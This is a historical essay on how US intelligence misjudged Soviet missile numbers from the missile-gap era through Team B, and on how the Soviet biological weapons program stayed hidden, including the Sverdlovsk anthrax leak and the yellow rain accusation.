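The Air Force's intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority", enough to force their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. In February 1960 he therefore forecast 640 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the majority forecast 350 to 450.

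He also treated Soviet secrecy as evidence, writing in June 1961 that the effort to hide the program showed how important it was to Soviet leaders. He wrote that if some of the sites he suspected turned out to be mistakes, others would "undoubtedly" replace them. He was partly right, because two of the complexes that American analysts found or thought they had found that summer were in places nobody had suspected. But no failed search could lower his estimate, because he could attribute every empty site to good concealment.

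The Army's intelligence chief argued the opposite. In August 1960 he wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". In June 1961 he and his Navy counterpart explained why the failure to find more launchers suggested that few existed. They argued that the Soviet missile was so large, and so dependent on railways, that American intelligence would probably have noticed if the Soviets were building launchers in substantial numbers. In other missile programs, the Soviets had built a trial launch site at a test range before or during work on operational sites. No such site for the ICBM had appeared at Tyuratam until 1960. They therefore estimated that the Soviets had "a few" launchers in mid-1961, which was correct.

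The Army and Navy's earlier estimates had been less accurate. In February 1960 they accepted the lower end of the range, about 140 launchers. That August they expected 200 by mid-1963, more than twice the later count. Parkinson and Potter judge that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August estimate served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. Even so, the Army and Navy's argument in June 1961 was better than the majority's, because it started from what a deployment program would have looked like.

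The State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, raised a different objection. He wanted the June 1961 estimate to give both the most likely size of the Soviet missile force and the largest possible size, which he put at 200 launchers. This was sensible because the evidence was so thin, and a president deciding how to protect American bombers needed to know what he could safely rule out.

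### Pressure from Congress

Politicians who attacked the estimates usually thought them too low. In 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the hearings on the bomber gap, accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet missile strength. He made the accusation within about a year of the agencies' judgement that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1960 or 1961.

The dispute peaked in January 1960, when Defense Secretary Thomas Gates testified that there was no missile gap. A year earlier, his predecessor, Neil McElroy, had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Gates explained that the intelligence agencies had begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The change was reasonable, but it sounded as if the administration had removed the gap by redefining it.

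On 29 January, Dulles appeared before a joint hearing chaired by Senator Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that the lower forecast rested on more evidence as well as a new yardstick. The committee's lawyer cross-examined him for hours. Dulles came away angry and ordered more intelligence work on the Soviet ICBM. By April, about 30 CIA analysts were working on it in a special task force.

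The demand for evidence also led to the last U-2 flight over the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers, whose planned route included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, another suspected site. According to Parkinson and Potter, photographs from the full flight would have identified launch facilities at both. The United States lost its best source of pictures, and the agencies disagreed more than ever in their August 1960 estimate, which they wrote without it.

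### Satellites, a spy and a new missile

In August 1960 a satellite from the secret Corona program returned 20 pounds of film, giving the agencies their first usable satellite pictures of the Soviet Union. The pictures had less detail than those from the U-2 but covered much more ground. They did not directly show any ICBM deployment. A mission launched on 10 December took the first pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk, although analysts did not firmly identify the site until 1962. In June and July 1961, sharper images revealed ICBM complexes under construction.

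Activity at the Soviet test range helped explain what the satellites were finding. In October 1960 a missile exploded at Tyuratam during a launch attempt, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Over several months, American analysts worked out what had happened and that the missile was a new type. Between January and mid-September 1961, Soviet crews carried out 39 launch operations at the range, 26 of them with new vehicles. At least one of the new vehicles was probably a smaller ICBM meant to replace the first.

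The third source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960. He first met his case officers in April 1961. According to a report of 16 May, he told them the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM program, but at that point it hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, since its whole economy could be directed to the task.

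The agencies did not rely on Penkovsky at once. A footnote to the June estimate cited an unnamed clandestine source, very probably Penkovsky, who had heard senior Soviet officers dismiss claims of hundreds of ICBMs as "idle talk", but the majority kept its figure of 50 to 100. His account became much more convincing once it agreed with the photographs and the tests. He also passed on secret Soviet military documents, which showed analysts how missile units were organised and how the Soviet military thought about strategy.

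By September the CIA and the other agencies had positively identified three complexes under construction, at Yur'ya, Yoshkar-Ola and Verkhnyaya Salda, and suspected a fourth at Kostroma. The launch pads resembled a new pair at Tyuratam that the agencies believed the Soviets had designed for the smaller missile. That missile would probably not be ready until the second half of 1962, so discovering the sites lowered the estimate of current strength, because crews could not yet use them. The agencies also judged that they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs, and many of the places they had suspected turned out to be empty.

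On 21 September they estimated 10 to 25 launchers. That was still too high by the later count, but far closer than the majority's earlier estimates. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the later count for that date is 91. They were now using complexes they could see and construction times they could measure. The Air Force's intelligence chief continued to dissent and still estimated about 50 launchers, partly because he thought aggressive Soviet foreign policy showed that the country's leaders had a substantial ICBM force.

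### Why the Soviets built so few

The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was powerful and reliable, and it later launched Soviet spacecraft for years. But it was hard to deploy in large numbers, because crews could not keep it fuelled for long and each site needed a lot of heavy equipment and a railway. The September 1961 estimators concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a small force of these missiles and press ahead with a better one. The replacement, the SS-7, used fuel that could be stored in the missile and needed much less support.

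The agencies inferred this decision from the tests and construction sites, and had no record of the leaders making it. If they dated it correctly, the Soviet government had already chosen to build few of these missiles when Khrushchev announced their mass production in early 1959.

Continued testing of the SS-6 had misled the agencies more than anything else. Parkinson and Potter call the testing the strongest evidence available at the time, and it supported the assumption that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely. Stoertz adds that the tests gave little hint of how hard such a cumbersome weapon would be to produce and deploy. But by June 1961 the agencies knew how big the missile was and how much equipment it required. The Army and Navy took these facts as reasons to expect few launchers, while the majority mostly used them to work out where the launchers might be.

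### Did the estimates cause the missile gap?

In his 1968 review, Stoertz concluded that the estimates had "contributed to" the missile-gap crisis but "did not cause it". He blamed the impression made by Soviet tests and space flights from the summer of 1957 onward, and public comparisons of the missiles the Soviets might have with those the United States planned to build. He noted that the agencies had neither made such comparisons nor published their estimates, though both defenders and critics of the administration used the estimates in public.

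Stoertz was not a neutral judge, because he had edited Kent's 1961 note and wrote the review for the Director of Central Intelligence to use with an incoming administration. He still admitted that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects and had not discovered the error until 1961.

Much of his verdict holds up. Everyone could see Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted in public, and Symington and the Air Force's generals wanted higher numbers than the CIA would give them. These critics would have found cause for alarm even if the secret estimates had been lower.

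His claim that the agencies made no comparisons is harder to accept. An NIE was not supposed to be a net assessment, but in February 1960 the agencies calculated how many ICBMs the Soviets would need to destroy American bases. They then wrote that 1961 would give the Soviet Union its best chance of "a decided military, political, and psychological advantage" over the United States. That comes close to describing a missile gap, so readers in the White House and the Pentagon did not need to make the comparison themselves.

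More accurate estimates might have helped the administration answer its critics, but the agencies could not have known in early 1960 that the true number would be four. At best they could have given a much wider range that started near zero and explained how little they had seen. Gates and Dulles would then have had to defend that range to senators who already suspected them of changing how the estimates were made, and without photographs, few of those senators would probably have believed them.

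## What did the missile gap do to arms policy, and did estimates then run too low?

By September 1961, when the agencies corrected their missile forecasts, the United States was planning a far larger missile force than it had planned four years earlier, and it kept enlarging the plan afterward. Fear of Soviet missiles explains part of this growth. But Eisenhower's last budget provided for about 1,100 long-range missiles on land and at sea, nearly two thirds of the 1,710 the country eventually deployed. Kennedy's administration decided on much of the rest after it knew the gap did not exist.

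### The Gaither report and Eisenhower's answer

In April 1957 the National Security Council ordered several studies of whether the United States should build shelters against nuclear attack. One went to a panel under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had led the Ford Foundation. More than ninety people worked on it, and they soon took up the wider question of whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack. They delivered their report on 7 November, a month after the first Sputnik. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted it in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

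The panel warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It wanted the United States to increase its initial ICBM force from 80 to 600 missiles, and its intermediate-range force, which would have to be based in allied countries, from 60 to 240. It also wanted to disperse and shelter the bombers. These measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Fallout shelters and better defences for cities would cost another $25 billion, when the whole defence budget was $38 billion a year.

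The panel took its view of Soviet forces from the intelligence agencies and complained of having "too few solid facts". But its most urgent advice did not depend on a missile gap. After the council discussed the report, Robert Sprague, who had replaced Gaither as director, told Eisenhower privately how few American bombers could have taken off on a recent day within the likely warning time. The Soviet Union could have exploited that weakness with bombers it already had.

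Eisenhower thanked the panel but resisted much of what it wanted. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*, he told the panel's leaders on 4 November that American forces were stronger than the panel had suggested and that aircraft would remain the main means of attack for another five years. He disliked "government by crisis" and doubted that Americans would carry a heavy burden indefinitely. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* records that three days later he asked his advisers to avoid both panic and complacency. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, thought a large shelter program would lose the United States its European allies, who could not build their own.

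The foreword to the 1976 reprint concludes that the Gaither report had no immediate effect beyond a slight rise in defence spending. That is fair about shelters, but it leaves out the missile plans. In February 1958 the Air Force cited the Gaither panel's figure of 600 missiles in *ICBM Force Objectives*, a memorandum on its own plans. That spring the Defense Department asked for 180 intermediate-range missiles instead of 120. A defence official defended the figure as a compromise between the Gaither recommendation and the Defense Department's original proposal, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 363d Meeting of the National Security Council*. Eisenhower objected that defence programs must not "pyramid" simply because they existed.

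By early 1959, according to Time's *Atlas at the Gap*, the U.S. government planned to have 200 Atlas and Titan ICBMs by mid-1963. In January 1960 Eisenhower approved a further increase, from 20 squadrons to 27, and raised the number of Polaris missile submarines from 9 to 12. Later in the same meeting, Defense Secretary Gates said the new intelligence estimate "virtually says there is no missile gap". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 430th Meeting of the National Security Council* records no suggestion to reconsider the increase.

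Vice President Richard Nixon pointed out that the comparison behind the gap was also lopsided, because it assumed that the Soviets would make no mistakes and the United States would make several. Eisenhower doubted that the Soviets would consider even 140 to 200 missiles decisive. He approved more American missiles even though he did not believe the worst forecasts. This suggests that pressure from the services and Congress, and a wish to replace ageing bombers, mattered at least as much to him as the estimates did.

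### Kennedy's campaign and McNamara's admission

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his Senate campaign of 1958 and his presidential campaign of 1960. His most powerful line, according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, was "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival". In October 1960 Kennedy told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. In a poll cited by History News Network, 47 per cent of Americans already thought the Soviet Union led in missile and rocket production.

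Kennedy probably did not know that there was no gap, although the same article quotes the historian Martin Walker's view that he did. Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy that summer, and Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that they discussed Soviet missiles. But Dulles's own agencies were still forecasting a large Soviet missile force, so he could not have told Kennedy that the gap was a myth. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, makes the more defensible criticism that Kennedy chose the Air Force's figures over lower official ones and consistently misdescribed which way the balance was moving.

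Kennedy's administration contradicted him about the missile gap within three weeks of taking office. In early February 1961 his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, held a background briefing, where officials speak to reporters on condition that they are not named. The next morning Kennedy read on the front page of the New York Times that a defence study had found no evidence of a gap, and he telephoned McNamara in a rage. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called it the administration's first embarrassment. Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", and the White House said that no study had reached a conclusion.

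McNamara was right, more than seven months before the agencies reached the same conclusion. According to Thielmann, the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs deployed than the United States during the years of the supposed gap. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* transcribes a secret White House recording in which McNamara and Kennedy later joked about the myth. McNamara blames it on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy counts himself among those who spread it.

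### Why a thousand Minutemen?

Kennedy sped up the missile programs before anyone had settled whether the gap existed. On 30 January 1961 he ordered faster work on Polaris. In March he announced a second acceleration, which Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, puts at 29 submarines with 464 missiles. He also doubled the factory capacity for Minuteman, a new solid-fuel ICBM that could wait in an underground silo for years, ready to fire almost at once.

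| Date of plan | Land-based ICBMs | Polaris submarines |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 80 in the first force | None yet approved |
| January 1960 | 27 Atlas and Titan squadrons | 12 |
| January 1961, Eisenhower's last plan | About 800, including 540 Minutemen | 19 |
| March 1961 | Double the Minuteman factory capacity | 29, with 464 missiles |
| **Final force, 1967** | **1,054: 1,000 Minutemen and 54 Titan IIs** | **41, with 656 missiles** |

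The final size of the Minuteman force is the hardest to explain as a response to Soviet missiles. From September 1961, McNamara had the corrected estimate, which forecast only about a hundred Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963. He still planned for many hundreds of Minutemen, and by the mid-1960s he had fixed the force at 1,000. He kept that number in his later memorandum *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, on strategic forces for fiscal years 1967 to 1971.

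McNamara said the extra missiles were a hedge, because the Soviet Union had the factories to build a large force quickly and the United States might find out too late to respond. This was a serious argument, since a missile program takes years and the intelligence agencies had just shown how little they knew. But it did not settle how many missiles to build. In January 1961 Pentagon analysts had told McNamara that the United States could keep a strong retaliatory force even against threats "larger by far than any indicated by intelligence estimates", according to a State Department *Editorial Note*. They thought a force able to survive an attack and strike back did not need to grow in step with the Soviet one.

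Christopher Preble (2004) lays more blame on the gap itself. In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, he argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify its buildup and won two supplementary appropriations in 1961 that raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. His account fits the first half of 1961 well but is less convincing for the following years, because the administration publicly announced in October 1961 that the United States was far ahead and then kept building.

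In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball instead explained the size of the missile force by bargaining inside the government. The Air Force wanted several thousand Minutemen, and the head of Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, spoke of 10,000. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. One, Jerome Wiesner, had sat on the Gaither panel's steering committee when it asked for 600 ICBMs. The journalist David Halberstam recounted that McNamara agreed with these advisers on the substance but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered".

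Bargaining explains the timing and the round number better than fear does, but the two explanations are compatible, because after three years of public alarm, a president who had campaigned on the gap could not easily propose only a few hundred missiles. Without the alarm, the United States would very probably still have built Minuteman and Polaris, which solved the real problem of protecting its forces from surprise attack, but it might well have built fewer of them, more slowly. Any estimate of how many fewer is a guess, because nobody knows what Congress would have accepted from a president who had not frightened it.

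### The exposed bluff and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen at Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still hit back with at least as much as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. Gresham, a popular military historian, describes the speech as a deliberate message to Khrushchev, who was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin. The administration wanted him to know that it had seen through his claims, without revealing its satellites or its spy, Oleg Penkovsky.

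Khrushchev was bluffing from weakness, and he once told his son that the number of Soviet missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He may have known how well the bluff was working, because the Soviets had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the national intelligence estimates, as the historian John Prados pointed out at the Kennedy Library. Tim Naftali, who has worked in the Soviet records, said there that Soviet leaders were not seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike and were afraid of an American attack. They had some grounds for this fear. *U S Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994), in The American Prospect, interprets a record of a July 1961 meeting as showing that American military and intelligence chiefs briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise attack, and that some of them expected a window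 of decisive missile superiority in late 1963.

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He planned to send about 60 of the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union had built in quantity for use against Europe. From Cuba they could reach much of the United States, so he could multiply the threat to American cities without waiting for new ICBMs. The United States discovered the missiles that October, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, and Khrushchev withdrew them.

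Historians disagree about why Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis in the State Department and later wrote its history, gave most weight to the nuclear imbalance and its public exposure. On this view, Gilpatric's speech helped cause the crisis because Khrushchev could no longer benefit from claiming missiles he did not have and needed a quick substitute. Other historians stress that he wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and was still trying to undermine. Khrushchev gave both reasons in his memoirs.

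The evidence does not settle whether Khrushchev sent the missiles to protect Cuba or to correct the nuclear balance. Conventional troops might have protected Cuba, so his choice of long-range nuclear missiles suggests that the wider balance mattered. But he would have been outnumbered in 1962 even without Gilpatric's speech. The speech changed what other governments believed about Soviet strength, while the American buildup was set to worsen the actual Soviet disadvantage each year.

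A similar dispute surrounds the huge Soviet missile program that followed. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told the American negotiator John McCloy after the crisis that the United States could never do this to the Soviets again. The agencies gave much the same explanation in the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, a 1972 estimate released in 2022. They wrote that Soviet leaders had recognised in the early 1960s that their forces were "conspicuously inferior" and had set out to reach at least rough parity.

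The Cuban missile crisis cannot have started the program, however, because the Soviet government had approved development of the SS-9, one of the program's main missiles, six months earlier, in April 1962. The American buildup is a likelier cause, but in 1972 the agencies also pointed to the influence of military interests in Moscow and the momentum of large weapons programs. Even if the United States had built 500 ICBMs instead of 1,054, the Soviet Union would probably still have wanted more than the hundred or so it had in 1963.

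### The forecasts fall behind

In an October 1963 estimate, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63*, the agencies counted 105 to 120 Soviet ICBM launchers ready for use, excluding those at the test range. They forecast 250 to 350 by mid-1965, which was about right, and 400 to 700 by mid-1969, which was far too low. By later American counts the Soviets had about 1,000 launchers in mid-1969 and about 1,300 in 1970. By October 1972 they had 1,527.

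The agencies had sensible grounds for caution in 1963. The Soviets had interrupted ICBM deployment during the summer and autumn of 1962. Work on all 18 known launch complexes had begun before December 1961, and the Soviets had cut back one of their two newer missiles. The analysts also thought the Soviet economy would struggle to pay for a large missile force, missile defences and a space race together. They saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in numbers and expected a "moderate pace".

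The agencies wrote that the Soviets might develop a smaller missile, put it in protected silos and have it ready in 1966 or 1967. The SS-11 fitted that description and entered service in 1966. But the agencies' high forecast allowed for little more than 200 launchers for a new missile of this kind, and by 1972 the Soviets had about 970 for the SS-11 alone.

Over the next two years the agencies raised their long-range forecast only a little. In April 1965 McNamara told an interviewer that the Soviets had decided they had lost the quantitative race and were not trying to catch up. Satellite photographs soon showed otherwise, with silos under construction across the country. Analysts could tell from a half-built silo what would be ready in a year or two, but not how many more silos the leaders would order after that. In 1972 the agencies wrote that they had never had solid evidence about future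 Soviet programs and did not expect to get any.

### Wohlstetter's charge

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the common belief that American officials always exaggerated the Soviet threat. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he compared the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries gave Congress during the 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed. The real number nearly always exceeded the middle of the forecast range and usually exceeded the top. The errors did not shrink much over the decade. Wohlstetter concluded that fear had not driven an endless American buildup, since officials had underestimated Soviet deployments and the United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967 while the Soviets kept adding them.

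His critics objected to his choice of figures, since the figures themselves were hard to dispute. He had started his count after the missile gap, the largest overestimate. He had also counted launchers and bombers but left out other weapons whose progress American officials had exaggerated, notably Soviet missile defences. Michael Nacht, a specialist in arms control, made several of these objections in a 1975 reply. Critics also pointed out that an arms race can continue in accuracy and warheads per missile after the number of launchers stops growing, as happened in the United States.

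Both sides had a point, because they were arguing about different claims. Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts of Soviet launchers in the 1960s ran consistently low, though not that forecasts ran low for every weapon or decade. This is strong evidence against the claim that such forecasts always run high. He also relied on public statements by defence secretaries, and one of them, McNamara, had a reason to prefer low Soviet figures while he was resisting the Air Force's demands for more missiles.

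### Team B

In 1976, amid charges of underestimation, George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed to let outside experts read the secret evidence and write estimates to compete with those of the agencies' analysts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, had pressed for the experiment. The best known of the three outside teams, usually called Team B, was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and examined Soviet strategic aims.

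Pipes's team accused the analysts of counting weapons while neglecting what Soviet officers wrote about using them, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The team believed that those leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. Its criticism of the analysts' methods had some merit, since in 1963 the agencies had misjudged how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. Military plans that became public after the Cold War also confirmed that Soviet commanders had seriously prepared to fight with nuclear weapons. But armies also prepare for wars their governments hope to avoid, so the plans do not show that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war.

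The team's specific forecasts did badly. The team suggested that the Soviets might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had built fewer than half that many. It also looked for a Soviet system that could find American submarines without relying on sound. When it found no evidence of one, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed it in secret. The Air Force's intelligence chief had reasoned the same way about missile sites in 1961.

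### Were analysts correcting for the last mistake?

Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers ran high until 1961 and low for most of the 1960s. Analysts who had predicted hundreds of missiles that never appeared may have been slow to predict hundreds more. After Wohlstetter and others complained about the low forecasts, they ran high again. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts and found that from 1974 to 1986 the agencies had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their intercontinental forces.

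A simpler explanation for the same sequence is that analysts projected the recent past forward each time, and Soviet leaders then changed course. In 1957 the Soviets were testing an ICBM and launching satellites, and analysts projected a steep rise. In 1963 deployment had just stalled, and analysts projected a moderate pace. By the mid-1970s they had watched a decade of rapid growth and expected more of it. The 1989 finding partly supports this explanation, because the high forecasts began two years before Team B met, so the team cannot have caused them all. Embarrassment over the missile gap may have added to the caution of the 1960s, but the reasons given in the 1963 estimate are enough to explain its low forecast, and they don't include the earlier mistake.

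## How did the Soviet biological weapons program stay hidden, and what did that cost?

In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty giving up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. A few months earlier, its leaders had secretly approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons program, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. American and British officials suspected for years that the Soviets were cheating, but they did not grasp how large the program was until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

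The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. The treaty bans its members from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows peaceful research and work on defences such as vaccines.

### Military laboratories and a civilian front

The Soviet government ordered its first work on biological weapons in 1928, and by the 1960s the armed forces had institutes for it at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The official archives remain closed. Much of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet scientists, about a dozen of whom spoke to the researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The program had stalled by the late 1960s, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). One participant recalled that the military command considered ending it, and many senior officials thought nuclear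 weapons had made it unnecessary.

Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov turned this around. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted money for modern genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov argued that the Americans were likely to use the new genetic engineering for weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. He reportedly said the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. Smirnov, who had directed the military program since the 1950s, took up the cause within the General Staff.

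A secret decree launched the new program in 1971. Within about two years the government had created Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to make medicines and vaccines for civilians. According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), a directorate of the Defence Ministry funded and supervised Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff. Many of its plants did make veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export. But *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) puts civilian work at not much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. The older military laboratories continued to operate alongside Biopreparat, and the Agriculture Ministry had its own institutes for weapons against crops and livestock.

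Estimates of the program's staff range from several thousand to about 65,000, largely because they count different people. The Guardian's 2001 obituary of the first defector mentioned several thousand scientists and technicians in Biopreparat's secret laboratories. The larger figures, as in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), also include support staff and people in other ministries.

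| Part of the program | Davis | Smithson | Issues in Science and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | At least 50,000 | About 30,000 in weapons work | About 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers |
| Military institutes | About 15,000 | About 15,000 | About 15,000 |
| Agriculture Ministry | No separate figure | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| **Sum or stated total** | **At least 65,000** | **About 65,000** | **About 65,000, plus smaller groups** |

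The totals are similar, but the groups for which Smithson gives figures add up to only about 55,000. She also relies heavily on the later defector Ken Alibek, so her total does not independently confirm his account. Most of these people did not know that they were working on weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees held the clearance for offensive work. The program was enormous by any of these counts, but it would be badly wrong to say that it employed 65,000 weapons scientists.

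Site counts have a similar problem. Davis lists 52 sites under Biopreparat, but some were workshops or garages. Smithson counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program, a little under 40 of them in Biopreparat.

### Why it was hard to see

Analysts could count missile launch sites in satellite photographs, but biological weapons laboratories were harder to identify because they need little that a vaccine institute doesn't already have. Smithson points out that companies use the same fermenters to make medicines and dairy products, and that the buildings show few outward signs of their purpose. According to Smithson, even a visitor inside has trouble telling peaceful work from military work.

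Human sources might have made up for the weak photographs, but the Soviets divided the work so that few people could describe much of it. New scientists took what looked like ordinary research jobs. Officials told those with a higher clearance that they were defending the country against an American weapons program. Scientists learned that the work was offensive only at the next level, and even then they saw only parts of it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, watched them all and let only a few travel abroad. In high-level papers, officials used the phrase "special problems" instead of "biological weapons."

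Even a well-placed spy might not have proved that the Soviets were breaking the treaty. In a declassified assessment, the CIA explained that the Soviets could limit their research and testing to work that might pass as defensive, yet make enough agent for weapons within months of starting production. Analysts judging compliance therefore had to work out what a laboratory was for, which they could not do by counting its equipment.

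The Biological Weapons Convention gave Western governments no right to inspect Soviet facilities. Britain's original draft had included a ban on research and on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, as the Virtual Biosecurity Center notes. The Soviet case suggests that many governments are too pessimistic in still believing that inspectors could not verify such a treaty. When Western experts first entered Biopreparat sites in 1991, they came away more suspicious than before. Inspectors in the 1970s might not have proved a violation, but they would probably have given analysts much better reasons to look for one.

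Western governments had also stopped looking very hard. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Davis writes that American and British officials then let their specialists retire or move to other work, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. He blames "nuclear blindness", his term for the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. Nixon's decision had left the impression that biological weapons were uncontrollable and that the United States had failed to make usable ones, although its program had succeeded. In 1979 a senior British official still described the threat as nebulous.

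Western officials had reason to doubt the value of biological weapons, and many Soviet generals shared those doubts. But the officials were wrong to use them to predict what the Soviet government would do. Ovchinnikov needed money for his science and Smirnov wanted to save his program, and neither had to convince every general that the weapons would be useful in war.

### What Western governments suspected

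American agencies had suspected the Soviet program for years before 1989, when it is commonly said to have been detected, and they accused the Soviet Union publicly in the 1980s. But they underestimated the program, missing its scale and organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who rate American intelligence on the subject as thin before 1972, often of dubious value in the 1970s, and somewhat better during the 1980s.

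The improvement began with an accident in Sverdlovsk, where at least 68 people died of anthrax in April and May 1979. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first rumours that October. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the American response through declassified documents. At first, CIA analysts thought the evidence was too weak to blame illegal weapons. They and their colleagues then reviewed satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. They had collected some of the best evidence months earlier, but they needed the rumours to know what to look for.

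By March 1980 the agencies were much more confident. In the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, all but the State Department found a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological weapons program at the site. They argued that the number of victims implied more anthrax than peaceful work would require, and that a vaccine accident did not explain the outbreak. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them. It may have been right about the site, since according to Zilinskas the Soviets closed the plant shortly after the accident and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

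The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he doubted the agencies' explanation. Most of the agencies' reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States and called it "completely plausible". The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

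Meselson changed his mind after he was able to investigate for himself. His team visited the city in 1992 and 1993, studied autopsy slides and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The zone ran in the direction the wind had blown shortly before the outbreak. They concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the site.

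The agencies had been right about the source, but they wrongly thought inhaled anthrax always killed quickly, so they attributed the later deaths to meat from infected cattle. Meselson's team found that the disease could take weeks to appear. The two sides continued to disagree about the size of the release, which mattered because a very small one could have come from defensive research. American specialists insisted that the release was far larger, and Alibek later supported them by saying that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People involved in the program blamed the release on maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter.

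### Yellow rain

In the same years the United States made a second accusation, which was probably a false alarm. It said that the Soviet Union's allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with fungal toxins, which became known as "yellow rain". In a special estimate of February 1982, summarised by Wampler and Blanton, US intelligence agencies said the explanation that best fitted all the evidence was that the Soviets had developed the toxins and helped Lao and Vietnamese forces turn them into weapons. They also said that thousands of people had died since 1976.

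Later investigators, including Meselson, found the charge unsubstantiated, and insider accounts of the Soviet program have not revealed any production of these toxins. People may still have died from other causes, including other chemicals, in the wars where the reports arose. But the agencies had fitted many uncertain reports to a single explanation and stated it more confidently than the evidence justified.

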